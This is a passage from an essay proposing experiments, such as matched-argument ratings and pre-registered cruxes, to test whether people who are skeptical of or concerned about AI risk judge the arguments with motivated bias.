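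The same experiment would be easy to run with AI. Researchers could give newcomers a balanced set of readings and tell half of them before reading, and half afterwards, which side they would have to argue. To study money, they could give some participants a small investment in AI companies and others an investment that would gain if governments restricted AI. Neither version would prove that any particular skeptic is biased, since the stakes would be much smaller than a career. But the experiments would show how easily motives can sway people's reading of these arguments, and whether they do so equally in both directions.

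Researchers could test for bias by asking skeptics and concerned people to rate pairs of arguments that have the same flaw but opposite conclusions. One argument might be that people wrongly feared earlier technologies, so fears about AI are wrong too. The other might be that experts wrongly dismissed earlier technologies, so those who dismiss the danger of AI are wrong too. Both have the flaw of picking convenient examples from history. A skeptic who notices this flaw only in the second argument, or a concerned person who notices it only in the first, is judging arguments by their conclusions.

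Finding well-matched pairs takes work. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether conservatives, liberals or people at the extremes are the most rigid. Researchers who disagreed about the answer designed the study together. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity and kept only one, how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence. They then tried out 26 pairs of political statements on about 2,000 people, and kept pairs and sources of information that all the researchers considered fair. In two studies with 6,181 people, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is far too small a difference to explain why the two groups disagree. Researchers who disagree about AI could prepare a test in the same way, though they might struggle to find sources that both sides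 trust equally.

Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because people can criticize evidence and still accept it. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They rated the research less favorably than other people did, yet substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A good test on AI would therefore record both how people rate each argument and how it changes their estimates of the risk.

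Unlike 80 hours of debate, such a test could separate bias from worldview. Suppose, again only for illustration, that skeptics would have a 30% chance of rating matched arguments even-handedly if they were biased and a 90% chance if they had a different worldview. An even-handed result would then favor worldview by 3 to 1. The concerned reader in the earlier example, who thought bias three times as likely as worldview, would now consider the two equally likely.

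In a third kind of test, researchers ask people in advance what would change their minds, then check whether it does. A biased skeptic should change their view as much as they said they would after reassuring news, but less than they said after alarming news. A biased concerned person should do the reverse. Researchers don't have to decide how strong the evidence is, because the participants have already done so.

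It is the only one of the three that anyone seems to have begun on AI risk. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 collaboration will resolve by 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues report one early sign of how people behave. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. A few of them then lowered their estimates substantially within weeks because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this seems inconsistent with what the participants had said. But these participants became less worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect from people who cling to their fears. The most likely explanation is that people are bad at predicting their own reactions, which would also make it harder to detect bias in 2030.

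The researchers should ask for new estimates as soon as each question resolves, before other news can affect the answer. They will also have to allow for ordinary mistakes, since they discarded thirteen of the original forecasts, about 2%, because the numbers contradicted each other. People can pass this test and still be biased. Eve said in 2023 that her or his estimate would stay at 3% after a wave of deadly AI cyberattacks. If the attacks happen and the estimate doesn't change, Eve will have been consistent, but a critic could still ask why such an event should make no difference.
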